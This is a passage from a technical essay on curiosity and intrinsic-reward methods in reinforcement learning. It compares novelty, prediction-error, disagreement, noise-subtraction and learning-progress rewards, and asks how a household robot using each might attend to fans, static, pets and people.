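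A company that trains a robot in hundreds of simulated homes would therefore probably choose an episodic bonus. After the sale, the robot would spend every day in one home. If it went on learning with the same reward there, the bonus would keep renewing its interest in the same people.

Multiplying the two kinds of reward is a compromise that worked in all four simple tests in the 2023 study. After 10,000 sightings, the first look at the sofa in the morning would give 0.01 instead of 1. But a person in a new outfit would still give the full reward, because that sight is new in both counts. A very long memory would have a similar effect. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* describes a memory that reached back thousands of episodes in *Montezuma's Revenge*, or several years if an episode were a day.

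Resetting the memory does not solve the noise problem either. Hou and colleagues tested an episodic bonus, based on how much an image differs from earlier ones, on the digit pairs from Mavor-Parker and colleagues. The bonus stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

### People who kept exploring a random region

An experiment with people gives some idea of how a novelty reward works in a highly random environment. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment of 61 states, each shown as an image on a screen. Participants moved between states by clicking one of three discs. Six states formed a path towards the goals, two were traps, and fifty made up a random region with no reward. In each of these fifty, one disc led back to the path and the other two led to another of the fifty at random.

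The participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had arranged the environment so that each person would reach the same one almost every time. Those who had found the 2-franc goal therefore had a reason to keep looking, while those who had found the 4-franc goal did not. The researchers recruited 63 people through a university website and analysed the data of 57, after excluding two who did not finish and four who took unusually long.

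The 2-franc group spent the most time in the random region, and their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept going there, although they had nothing to gain. When the researchers later asked all 57 participants to draw how the images were connected, 30 correctly drew the entire path from the traps to the last state before the goal, so being lost does not fully explain the time spent in the random region.

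Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four versions of a learning program to the participants' choices. One version had an intrinsic reward for novelty, one for surprise, and one for information gain, which is how much an observation changes the learner's model. The fourth had no intrinsic reward. The researchers fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty version described most people best, and the information-gain version came second. Given a person's earlier choices, the novelty version predicted the next click correctly more than 40 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

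The formula helps explain why the attraction lasted. The novelty version used −log p, where p is the share of all visits that went to a state. If someone visits fifty states equally often, each state gets at most a fiftieth of all visits, so its novelty stays at 5.6 bits or more however long this continues. A reward of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, would have fallen to 0.1 after a hundred visits to each. A robot with the logarithmic reward and the detailed record of 10,000 states could likewise keep receiving at least 13 bits for each sighting of a person, as long as it saw all the states equally often.

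Modirshanechi and colleagues regard their program, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a summary of the data, not a claim that people compute novelty this way. They also point out that clicking for a new image resembles changing channels or scrolling through videos more than watching a flickering screen.

The researchers also simulated 1,500 artificial agents with a novelty reward weighted to match human behaviour, and these agents kept returning to the random region too. So a novelty reward can sustain this behaviour in a program. But a robot's engineer may give the reward a much lower weight. The agents also received each state as a ready-made label, whereas a robot would have to work out whether two camera images showed the same thing.

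## Separating noise from ignorance

A robot rewarded for prediction error or novelty can keep watching a cat long after it has stopped learning anything from it. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a better reward should separate irreducible noise from reducible uncertainty early in training, and fade to zero once the robot understands its surroundings. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers proposed four main ways to do this. None of them makes a cat uninteresting from the start, because a cat also has habits that a robot can learn.

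### Features learned from the robot's own actions

A robot that predicts pixels will stay curious about leaves in a breeze, although they make no difference to it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* therefore divides everything that can change the robot's view into three groups: things the robot controls, things it doesn't control that can still affect it, such as a car with another driver, and things like the leaves. The aim is to describe each image in a way that leaves out only the leaves and their like. The method works as follows:

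1. An encoder network turns each camera image s into a list of numbers φ(s), called features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the robot took in between. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve this guess.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The reward is the forward model's error, (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where s′ is the next image, φ̂(s′) the prediction of its features and η a scaling factor.

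Moving leaves don't help to identify the robot's action, so training doesn't push the encoder to record them. In the main test, white noise covered 40 per cent of the agent's view in a maze where the goal was 270 steps away by the shortest route. An agent using this encoder's features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise.

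The features should keep people and pets who react to the robot, especially when nothing else in the image reveals what it did. Someone who ignores the robot should largely drop out of the features, as with the similar network in *Never Give Up*. Suppose a robot with no microphone beeps, and the only change in its camera image is that a dog turns its head. The encoder has to record the dog's head because it is the only evidence of the beep, and the robot gets a reward whenever it mispredicts how the dog will respond. If the robot turns its camera instead, the whole image shifts, which identifies the action well enough without the dog.

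For the same reason, the features may leave out things that can affect the robot. A child riding a scooter towards the robot gives no clue to the robot's last action, so training doesn't ensure that the encoder records the child.

Noise that the robot triggers itself is harder to exclude, because it does carry information about the action. Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe an example in *Bank Heist*, a video game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes. The banks reappear in random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent rewarded only for errors in predicting these features kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. In the simulated car test of Hou and colleagues, the prediction-error agent that did so badly with noise on demand used the same kind of features.

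### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five world models instead of one. Each starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the robot's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over k of ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fₖ(x, a) is what model k predicts for observation x and action a, and f̄ is the average of the five models' predictions. The formula does not use the action's outcome, so the robot can calculate the reward before acting.

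In an unfamiliar room the models' predictions differ, because no data has yet corrected the models' different starting points. As data comes in the predictions converge, even where the outcome is random, since the best prediction of a random outcome is its mean. The cat from the earlier example moves its head ten centimetres left or right with equal probability, so all five models end up predicting that the head will stay where it is. Every prediction is wrong by ten centimetres every time, but the predictions are the same, so the reward is zero.

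Noise still affects how long this takes. If each model averages what it has seen, the variance between them after n observations is roughly σ²/n. For this cat, σ² is 100 square centimetres, so the reward is about 1 after a hundred observations and 0.1 after a thousand, while a reward for squared error would still be 100. A cat that moved its head by one centimetre would produce a hundredth of the disagreement after the same number of observations. A robot would therefore be more drawn to the livelier cat at first, though the attraction fades.

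Rewarding disagreement may also help with things that are too complicated for the robot to learn. Pathak and colleagues mention a bunch of keys, whose movements aren't random but are so hard to predict that a robot arm rewarded for prediction error could play with the keys indefinitely. If five small networks all settled on the same poor prediction, the keys would stop giving any reward, and so would a toddler's swinging arms.

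On the digit pairs described earlier, disagreement fell almost to zero for both the random and the predictable pairs. In the maze with the television, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better than one rewarded for prediction error, and without the television the two did about equally well.

Pathak and colleagues also tried the method on a physical robot arm with three objects on a table. After 700 interactions, they gave the arm new objects. It touched one in 67 per cent of its actions when rewarded for disagreement, 17 per cent when it moved at random and 1 per cent when rewarded for prediction error. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the arm also learned in different ways. With disagreement, it improved its policy by following the slope of the reward formula directly, while with prediction error it had to learn by trial and error. Nothing on the table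 moved by itself either, so the experiment is little evidence of how the arm would respond to a pet.

The extra models take up memory, which may be scarce on a household robot. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for a set of disagreeing models and 2.65 million for a single one. The overhead can be lower if the models are small and predict a compressed description of the image. Such models added little computation in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020).

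Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they gave agents a source of very varied noise. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they added an action that replaced the next view with random photographs. Disagreement had worked with a simpler noise source in a grid of rooms, but it failed in both games, and it did even worse in *Super Mario Bros.* when random pixels replaced the photographs. The researchers suspect that the method fails when the noise source contains many new states. A person seen from every angle and in every posture might have a similar effect.

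### Subtracting the predicted noise

The method that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose instead, the *aleatoric mapping agent*, needs only one network with two outputs. One output, f, predicts the next observation. The other, Σ, predicts the variance of that observation. The reward is

r = |s′ − f|² − λΣ

where s′ is what the robot then observes and λ is the weight given to the predicted noise. For the cat that moves its head by ten centimetres, the squared error is 100, the predicted variance is also 100, and with λ = 1 nothing is left.

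The robot never observes the variance directly, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. Training minimises

|s′ − f|²/Σ + b·log Σ

Increasing Σ reduces the first term but increases the second, which is weighted by b. If the average squared error in some situation is E, the sum is smallest at Σ = E/b, so with b = 1 the network learns to predict its own average squared error.

E includes everything the network gets wrong, whether through noise or ignorance. If the network is too small to learn how a toddler moves, it can still learn to predict a large Σ for toddlers, and the reward disappears even though there is more to learn. In a situation unlike any in its training data, Σ may be far too large or far too small. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove exactly the part of the error that comes from noise.

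The choice of λ decides whether the robot seeks noise or avoids it. If Σ equals the true variance σ², the average reward is

(f − μ)² + (1 − λ)σ²

With λ = 0.5, half the noise still counts as reward. With λ = 2, which the researchers used in the two video games, noise lowers the robot's reward. The cat in the comparison with the fan and the television had a noise floor of 0.4. Once the robot knew this cat well, it would get −0.4 for each observation, so it would earn more by leaving the room.

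In the grid of rooms, the trap barely affected an agent that subtracted the predicted noise. This agent also did better than all four alternatives in the two video games with random photographs. In *Bank Heist*, combining the subtraction with features learned from the agent's own actions stopped it from endlessly driving in and out. Subtracting noise from pixel errors gave less consistent results in that game, where four of the five agents explored well and one stopped exploring.

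The method is also sensitive to its settings. With b = 0.1, the agent in the grid visited 100 states without the trap and 92 with it. With b = 1, it visited 85 without the trap and only 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the sparse observations in the grid tend to keep the network from predicting any variance, which a low b corrects. But b = 0.1 can also raise Σ to ten times the actual error, so they set negative rewards to zero. They could find good settings by running the agent with and without the trap, but a manufacturer cannot easily do that for every home and pet.

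### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) describes a bet on a hidden roll of a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss. Afterwards, though, they can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, and given that, the rules require the loss. A player who understands the rules has nothing to learn from another bet, even though they can't predict the result.

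To apply this to a learning agent, a network looks at each situation, action and outcome and produces a list of numbers, z, that should contain only what nobody could have known beforehand. A second network then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the situation, the action and z. The reward is

r = (1/c)·‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log[p(z | x, a)/p(z)]

where x′ is the outcome, f the reconstruction and c a constant that balances the two terms. The first term is large if the outcome remains unexplained even with the help of z. The second is large if z contains something that the robot could have worked out from x and a. Without it, the first network could simply copy the whole outcome into z, and the reward would be zero even for things the robot has yet to learn.

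The robot can't predict whether the man leaving his bedroom will go to the kitchen or the bathroom. Afterwards, z can record "kitchen", and a robot that knows how he walks can reconstruct the rest, so his choice gives it no reward. If he comes home on crutches, the robot gets a reward again until it can reconstruct his new movements.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward reaches zero once the networks have learned everything, provided they can represent it. In their main test, an agent had to get past four blocks in a maze while seeing only the five-by-five grid of squares around it. In one version the blocks moved back and forth at random, as a crude stand-in for animals. An agent with ordinary prediction-error curiosity hardly got past the first two blocks, because their movement kept giving it reward. The agent with hindsight explored the whole maze, as did one with random network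 distillation.

In another version, doing nothing filled the agent's view with random pixels. The ordinary agent then did nothing over and over, while the agent with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. The researchers also made the controls in *Montezuma's Revenge* unreliable, so that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action. With curiosity as its only reward, the ordinary agent made no progress, while the agent with hindsight found most of the rooms. All these results come from three runs per method.

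### What a perfect filter leaves of the cat

In the earlier example, the robot's reward for watching the cat was 0.4 + 0.6·exp(−n/100) after n observations. The 0.4 is noise and the rest is ignorance. A perfect filter would remove the 0.4 and leave the rest unchanged:

| Observations so far | Fan | Cat, no filter | Cat, perfect filter | Static, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
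| 10 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.40 | below 0.001 | 0 |

The filter reduces the total reward from the cat over the first thousand observations from about 460 to about 60. But the static's reward falls from 1,000 to zero, and the fan gives only about 10 with the filter, so the cat becomes the most rewarding thing in the room. The fan is more rewarding than the cat only for about the first six observations of each.

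At one observation a second, the robot would learn nearly everything about this cat in seven minutes. A real cat would take much longer, because the robot would have to learn separately how the cat hunts a fly, washes itself and begs for food. People have far more habits than a cat, and a guest brings new ones.

The scaling step that Burda and colleagues use could also undo some of the benefit, because it would enlarge the robot's remaining reward from the cat relative to its reward for errands.

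### Why the separation is hard

A robot that has seen a cat jump off a chair once cannot know whether the cat always does so when the robot comes in. To estimate how much of the cat's behaviour is random, the robot has to see the same situation many times, and in a home the same situation rarely recurs exactly. Meanwhile, the robot is still rewarded for noise. On the digit pairs, Hou and colleagues found that an aleatoric mapping agent needed about 400 training steps before its reward for the random pairs disappeared. Until then, it gave the random and predictable pairs different rewards, so an agent would have favoured the random ones. Their own method, which rewards learning progress, needed about 150 steps.

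A robot can also make the opposite mistake and lose interest in things it has not yet learned. This would happen if the models in its ensemble converged on the same output too early, which Jarrett and colleagues note they often do. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) measured disagreement of only about 10⁻⁷ between five networks that estimated future rewards. That was too small to be useful, so in practice their agent relied on counts of how often it had met a situation.

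People also change their behaviour. Suppose a man alternates each month between early shifts, when he always goes to the kitchen first, and late shifts, when he always goes to the bathroom first. In a model that averages all his mornings, his choice would look random and be filtered out as noise. A model that gives more weight to recent mornings would be wrong for a few days after each change and then right again. Those errors are reducible, so even a perfect filter would let them through, and the robot would become interested in the man again every month.

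The most important difficulty with living things is that the causes of their behavior are often hidden. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a curious warehouse robot that gets distracted by another robot because it doesn't understand what that robot is trying to do. The other robot may be following a simple plan, but if the curious robot can't detect it, a good filter will treat the movements as noise, and the distraction should end.

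But this also means that better sensors or a longer memory can make people more attractive to a robot with a filter. A longer memory would let the robot learn to predict the man's walk back to the kettle, which the filter would otherwise treat as noise. If the robot were rewarded for raw prediction error instead, the same improvement would eventually make him less attractive, because it lowers the error that remains after the robot has learned all it can.

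### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Hou and colleagues compared three of these methods directly in their car test. The figures show the share of all combinations of position and speed that the agent reached, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in action-prediction features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

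Disagreement, the second oldest of the four ideas, held up best. The reward for learning progress reached 67.0 per cent with noise, but its results varied so much between runs that its advantage over disagreement may be due to chance. The aleatoric mapping agent covered little ground even without noise, so its low score can't be due to the noise alone. Hou and colleagues did not include Curiosity in Hindsight, and its strong results from 2022 have yet to be compared with those of the newer methods.

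Theoretical work has clarified what the ideal reward would be. Viteri and colleagues consider an agent that knows a finite list of ways the world might work and gives each a probability. They prove that if the agent is rewarded for the total information it gains, without discounting, a policy that explores strictly better by their definition always earns more reward. The same holds for some other rewards for changes in belief, such as one based on the squared change in each probability, but some others can favour less information that arrives in stages over complete information that arrives at once. A robot with one of those rewards might prefer a person who reveals their habits gradually to a manual that explains the whole house. Computing the information gained is also much harder for camera images than for a short list of possible worlds.

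The test closest to the question about pets used simulated butterflies. Furutanpey and Dustdar put agents in a 10-by-10 grid where butterflies moved at random. An agent could catch them but got no reward for doing so. Over 15 runs, an agent rewarded for disagreement among its models caught 1.72 butterflies per episode, fewer than the 2.29 that an agent moving at random would catch. The same kind of agent learned to find the exit of a maze, so it was capable of exploring. Its low catch is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to leave pets alone, and is what one would expect if the models had come to agree about the butterflies.

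Furutanpey and Dustdar's own agent was rewarded for reducible uncertainty and penalized for noise. It still caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, while simulated agents that could not see where the butterflies were caught 2.45 and an agent trained to catch them caught 4.11. In the last fifth of training, the curious agent stayed about four squares from the nearest butterfly, which Furutanpey and Dustdar describe as close pursuit. That distance is weak evidence, because two squares picked at random in this small grid are 6.6 steps apart on average, but the number of catches supports their reading.

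The agent caught butterflies because its record of each situation included the number still alive. Each catch therefore led to situations it had rarely met, and this outweighed the penalty for the butterflies' random movement. A household robot whose record included the cat's position might behave similarly. If the cat climbs onto the wardrobe only when something chases it, "cat on the wardrobe" is a rare situation, and the robot can create it by chasing the cat.

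## Learning progress: why a better curiosity reward can favour people

An engineer can also keep a robot away from noise by using a method Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, which rewards the robot for learning progress, or how much its predictions are improving. This doesn't require working out how noisy anything is. Television static gives no reward, because watching it doesn't improve the robot's predictions. A fan that the robot can already predict gives none either. In a home, the reward may well come from a person or a pet that the robot is still getting better at predicting.

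The basic form compares two versions of the world model on the same observation:

learning progress = error of the older model − error of the newer model

### From the fan to the cat

In the household example, the robot's prediction error after n observations was N + L·exp(−n/τ), where N is the noise floor, L is the part that the robot can learn away and τ sets how long this takes. Each further observation lowers the error by about

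(L/τ)·exp(−n/τ)

N does not appear in this formula, so noise gives no reward. With the same invented figures as before, the robot makes the following progress per observation:

| Observations so far | Fan | Cat | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.0054 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| 100 | below 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |

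The fan gives the larger gain at first, mainly because the robot learns it faster. A robot that always chooses the larger gain watches the fan for about 28 observations, until the fan's gain has fallen to 0.006, and then turns to the cat. It still returns to the fan at times, because each look at the cat lowers the cat's gain a little and the fan's gain is soon the larger one again. But the fan's gain falls ten times as fast, so from then on the robot looks at the cat about ten times for every look at the fan.

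However long the robot watches, its total progress can't exceed L, which is 1 for the fan and 0.6 for the cat. If it were rewarded for prediction error instead, it would keep getting 0.4 per observation from the cat. A robot rewarded for progress is therefore less and less drawn to the cat. After 500 observations, the gain is down to 0.00004, and it recovers only if the cat's behaviour changes. If a second cat moves in and the first one starts hiding, giving the robot 0.3 of error that it can learn to eliminate, the gain rises again to 0.003.

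### Progress and information

The ideal that learning progress approximates is *information gain*, which measures how far an observation changes the robot's beliefs about how the world works. Let θ stand for one possible set of rules. The robot gives it the probability p(θ) before it observes s, and p(θ | s) afterwards. Then

information gain = Σ p(θ | s)·log[p(θ | s)/p(θ)]

where the sum runs over all the sets of rules that the robot considers possible. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for a model whose predictions weigh all these possibilities correctly

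expected surprise = expected information gain + entropy of the noise

Suppose the robot thinks two rules are equally likely. Either the cat always comes when somebody opens a tin, or it comes half the time, at random. The robot then estimates a 75 per cent chance that the cat will come, and its average surprise is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits is information about which rule is right and 0.50 bits is noise. If the cat does come at random, the robot will eventually be sure of it, and each tin after that will bring 1 bit of surprise but no information about the rule.

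Engineers usually measure the improvement in predictions instead of the information gain. The result depends on which observations they use to measure it. Suppose a world model predicts 0.5 for a coin toss, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The coin lands heads, and training moves the prediction to 0.6. The squared error for that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress, but the expected error for the next toss has risen from 0.25 to 0.26. If the reward measures improvement on the toss the model has just trained on, a coin can keep producing small rewards even though there is nothing to learn.

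Measuring the improvement on later observations avoids this. Elmoznino and colleagues use a network that adapts its predictions to the record of events so far, without retraining. They hide one observation from the record and see how much worse the later predictions become. In *Mastermind*, where the player works out a hidden code of coloured pegs, they made the feedback for one colour random. An agent rewarded for surprise then learned less about the code than one that guessed at random. Agents rewarded for progress still did well, whether progress was measured on later observations or on the latest one. Without the random feedback, the reward for surprise worked about as well as the other rewards.

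Where a cat is now depends on where it was a second ago, whereas the feedback on a guess in *Mastermind* doesn't depend on the previous guess. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in cases like the cat's, their reward for improving later predictions contains an extra term that never disappears. Even a robot that knows all the cat's habits can predict its next position better if it has just seen where the cat is, and the reward counts this as progress. The robot might therefore keep checking on the cat after it has nothing left to learn about its habits.

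### An agent that preferred animate behaviour

Kim and colleagues tested whether a reward for learning progress makes an agent watch things that behave like living beings. At each step, their agent could stay still or turn 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees to either side. Each quarter of the virtual room contained a few objects, such as a teddy bear or roller skates, and one or two spheres that moved according to a script. The spheres had no faces or limbs, so the agent could recognise animate behaviour only from their movement.

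Some spheres stayed still, moved back and forth, or moved at random. The animate scripts were more complicated. In "reaching", a sphere visited the objects around it, and in "chasing", one sphere fled from another. In "mimicry", one sphere copied another's path after a delay. A "peekaboo" sphere hid behind an object when the agent looked at it, and then peeked out. Each of these four scripts had a fully predictable version and one with some randomness, and the researchers ran all eight versions in two rooms. The mixed room also contained a still sphere, one that moved back and forth, and one that moved at random. In the noisy room, the other three quarters of the room all contained random movement.

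Their reward, *γ-Progress*, compares the current world model with an older one that slowly follows it. After each training update, the weights of the older model change as follows:

old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × new weights

With γ = 0.9995, the old weights are an average over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about 8,000 steps in the room. The reward is the old model's error minus the new model's error. A simpler method, *δ-Progress*, compares the current model with a saved copy from δ updates earlier. Storing many copies takes too much memory, so the researchers used δ = 1, which often left the two models too similar to produce a useful reward.

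The gap matters because improvement builds up over many observations. In the household example, one observation improves the robot's predictions of the new cat by 0.006, while a hundred improve them by 0.38 in total. A long gap also makes the robot lose interest late, because the reward continues until the old model has caught up, even if the new one stopped learning some time ago.

The table gives the results for all eight behaviours together. Each score is the final error of an agent that turned at random divided by the final error of the curious agent, so a score of 2 means the curious agent had half the error. The last two columns count the behaviours for which the agent preferred random movement and those for which it showed no clear preference.

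| Reward | Score, mixed room | Score, noisy room | Fixed on noise | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

An agent counted as fixed on noise if, in the noisy room, its ratio of time watching the animate sphere to time watching random ones was more than two standard deviations below the ratio for random turning. The scores for γ-Progress vary a lot between behaviours, with standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29, but its lead over the other rewards is large. In the noisy room, the γ-Progress agent learned fastest and ended with the lowest error for all eight behaviours.

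Disagreement did much worse here than in most of the tests described earlier. Kim and colleagues used three models instead of five, and found that the models did not settle on the same prediction for the random spheres, so the reward for noise never faded.

With γ-Progress, attention to the animate sphere often peaked early and then fell as the predictions became accurate, much as in the calculation for the cat. The researchers call this "losing interest". They also analysed 371 runs to see what determined the ratio of time spent on animate movement to time spent on random movement. Compared with random turning, γ-Progress raised this ratio by 2.24, and a reward for prediction error lowered it by 0.79. The choice of animate behaviour mattered much less. Peekaboo, the only behaviour that depended on where the agent looked, had no significant effect.

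These results are the best evidence so far that a reward for learning progress can favour animate things over boring or random ones. But the animate spheres were also the only ones whose behaviour was both complicated and learnable, so we can't tell whether the agent would prefer a living thing to an equally complicated machine.

The task was also easier than a robot's would be. Instead of camera images, the agent received the positions of the spheres and objects it was facing, and the researchers built into its world model which spheres interacted. A model that treated all the spheres together predicted so badly that they abandoned it. The agent couldn't approach anything, and the spheres followed fixed scripts. The learning curves and final errors come from the best five of ten runs with each reward, which may make every method look more reliable than it was.

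In a pilot experiment, Kim and colleagues used an eye tracker to record where twelve adults looked when shown small robotic balls that stayed still, moved regularly, moved at random or moved like the animate spheres. The participants quickly turned to the animate balls and preferred them to the rest, and their pattern of attention resembled that of the γ-Progress agent. The researchers say the pilot is too small to show which reward describes people best.

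### Why the virtual infant ignored its caregiver

In a later experiment that shared several authors with this one, γ-Progress had nearly the opposite effect. Doyle and colleagues' virtual infant, described earlier, started fewer games with this reward than one that acted at random. With a reward for disagreement, it started a game in 87 per cent of episodes.

A likely explanation is that the caregiver did nothing but look at the infant until the infant pointed at something. In the room with the spheres, the animate one moved whether or not the agent had learned to look at it, so there was always something to learn. A reward for learning progress can't draw an agent towards progress it has never made, whereas a new arm position earns a novelty reward immediately. This explanation is an inference, and each reward had only three runs. If it is right, a robot rewarded for learning progress might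 watch people who are busy with something and ignore a person who sits quietly waiting for it to act.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Instead of keeping an old copy of the world model, Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how wrong the old one was. They call the method *Learning Progress Monitoring*. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the world model predicts the next image, and the robot records the logarithm of the mean squared error.
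2. A queue of fixed length stores the most recent errors, together with the images and actions that led to them.
3. After a set number of steps, both networks train. The world model learns from the images collected, and the second network, the *error model*, learns from the queue how large the previous world model's error was, on average, for each image and action.
4. The reward is the error model's estimate minus the current world model's actual log error.

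Once the error model has learned the average error for static, the actual error is sometimes slightly above that estimate and sometimes slightly below it, so the reward averages zero.

Taking the logarithm of the error makes the robot's reward depend on relative rather than absolute progress, so halving a tiny error counts as much as halving a large one. For a fan without any noise, the log error would fall by 0.1 with every observation indefinitely, and the robot would never leave it for the cat. A real camera adds some noise, and if that gives the fan a noise floor of 0.01, the robot turns to the cat after about 74 observations, compared with 28 without the logarithm. A robot with this reward would therefore stay longer with things it can learn to predict almost perfectly, which are seldom living things.

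Hou and colleagues prove two theorems about the reward r. The first links it to information gain:

r ≥ information gain / c

where c is a positive constant. It adds that r is zero if the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, only then. This rules out a robot that learns a lot and gets little reward for it. But the inequality sets no upper limit on r, so a robot can in principle get a large reward for learning little.

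The second theorem shows that if the reward used the error of one particular older model instead of an average over possible ones, it could be negative even while the robot was learning. This can happen only if the current model is not the best possible fit to the data, as is normal for a neural network in training.

Both proofs assume that the likelihood of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error. Hou and colleagues justify this by treating the noise as independent from one observation to the next, with the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere. Noise in a home doesn't fit that description, since a cat is much less predictable than a wall. The researchers say the problem is hard to analyse without the assumption, and rely on experiments instead.

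The researchers compared the learning-progress method with others over ten runs in their 3D maze, which had 2,176 places to visit. It reached 1,348 places on average across the three versions of the maze, 95 more than the next best method. It reached 1,434 with the flickering wall, 1,340 with random photographs on demand, and about 1,269 without any noise. In the version without noise, a method based on how far an image is from earlier ones did slightly better, reaching 1,276. Oddly, the learning-progress method explored more with the flickering wall than without it, which suggests that chance plays a part in differences of this size.

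The researchers also used three Atari games, each with and without an action that replaced the image with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six comparisons. Adding the photograph action lowered its score by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method that scored highest in *Space Invaders* without the action scored zero with it. In another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million.

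### Rewarding what is left to learn

The reward in *Curiosity-Critic* starts from a different aim, that the world model should predict everything the agent has observed so far, not only the latest observation. The ideal reward after each update would therefore be the total fall in prediction error over all past observations, but calculating it would mean testing the model on all of them at every step.

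Fortunately, most of the terms cancel when one adds up the rewards over the whole of training. Suppose the error for one observation is 5 at first, 3 after the next update and 2 at the end. The two falls of 2 and 1 add up to 3, which is simply the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore receive the whole amount at once:

reward = current error − error that will remain at the end of training

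This is exact if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The agent doesn't know the second term in advance, so a small network, the *critic*, estimates it from the errors that remain just after each update. The critic learns quickly because it has to learn only how hard something is to predict, not what will happen. In the grid world where half the squares showed random pixels, its average estimate for the noisy half came within 5 per cent of the true noise floor after 400 of the 35,000 steps.

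The table shows each agent's average error in the learnable half at the end of the run, and how much of the last 5,000 steps it spent there. The values are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Current error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Random network distillation, using the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
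| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | practically 0% |

Rewarding learning progress over a single update did worse than random movement, probably for the reason the coin illustrates. The reward compared the older and newer models on the observation the newer one had just trained on, and a single update can greatly lower the error on that observation even when the square is noisy. Together with the weak results for δ-Progress, this suggests that a reward for learning progress works only if the comparison covers enough time or enough observations.

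The critic's reward measures how much the robot still has to learn about something, not how fast it is learning. For the invented cat this is 0.6·exp(−n/100), the same reward that a perfect noise filter would leave. A robot that starts with the fan would therefore turn to the cat after about five observations instead of 28. A blog post on *Curiosity-Critic* compares the critic to the instinct that makes a cat eventually walk away from a television it can't predict, but a home robot that left the television for this reason might well turn to the cat.

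The estimate also includes whatever this particular world model cannot learn, so a robot with a small model can lose interest in a toddler too early, as with the aleatoric mapping agent. *Curiosity-Critic* presents this as an efficient use of a limited model. The method has so far been tested only in the grid world, where only the agent moved.

### Whether a robot ever finishes learning a person

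In all these calculations the robot eventually loses interest, because they assume a fixed amount to learn. The proofs by Elmoznino and colleagues likewise assume that the rules of the world stay the same throughout an episode. People's habits change, so a robot may never finish learning them.

*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) describes an experiment close to this case. An agent chose which of several numbers to observe and predict. One was constant, one was very noisy, and one drifted slowly and endlessly. The researchers considered it ideal for the agent to observe the constant and noisy numbers until its prediction errors for them had come down, and then to concentrate on the drifting one. Several intrinsic rewards produced this behaviour. By the same standard, a robot that kept watching a person whose habits kept changing would be doing what its designers wanted.

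The strength of the attraction would depend on how fast the person changes. Suppose changes in someone's habits add d per observation to the error that the robot could remove by learning. If the robot keeps watching, this error settles at the level where the robot learns as fast as the person changes, so its progress is d per observation. If a month of changes adds 0.6 to this error, and the robot watches for three hours a day at one observation a second, then d is about 0.000002. This is roughly a three-thousandth of the progress per observation that the robot made with the cat at first.

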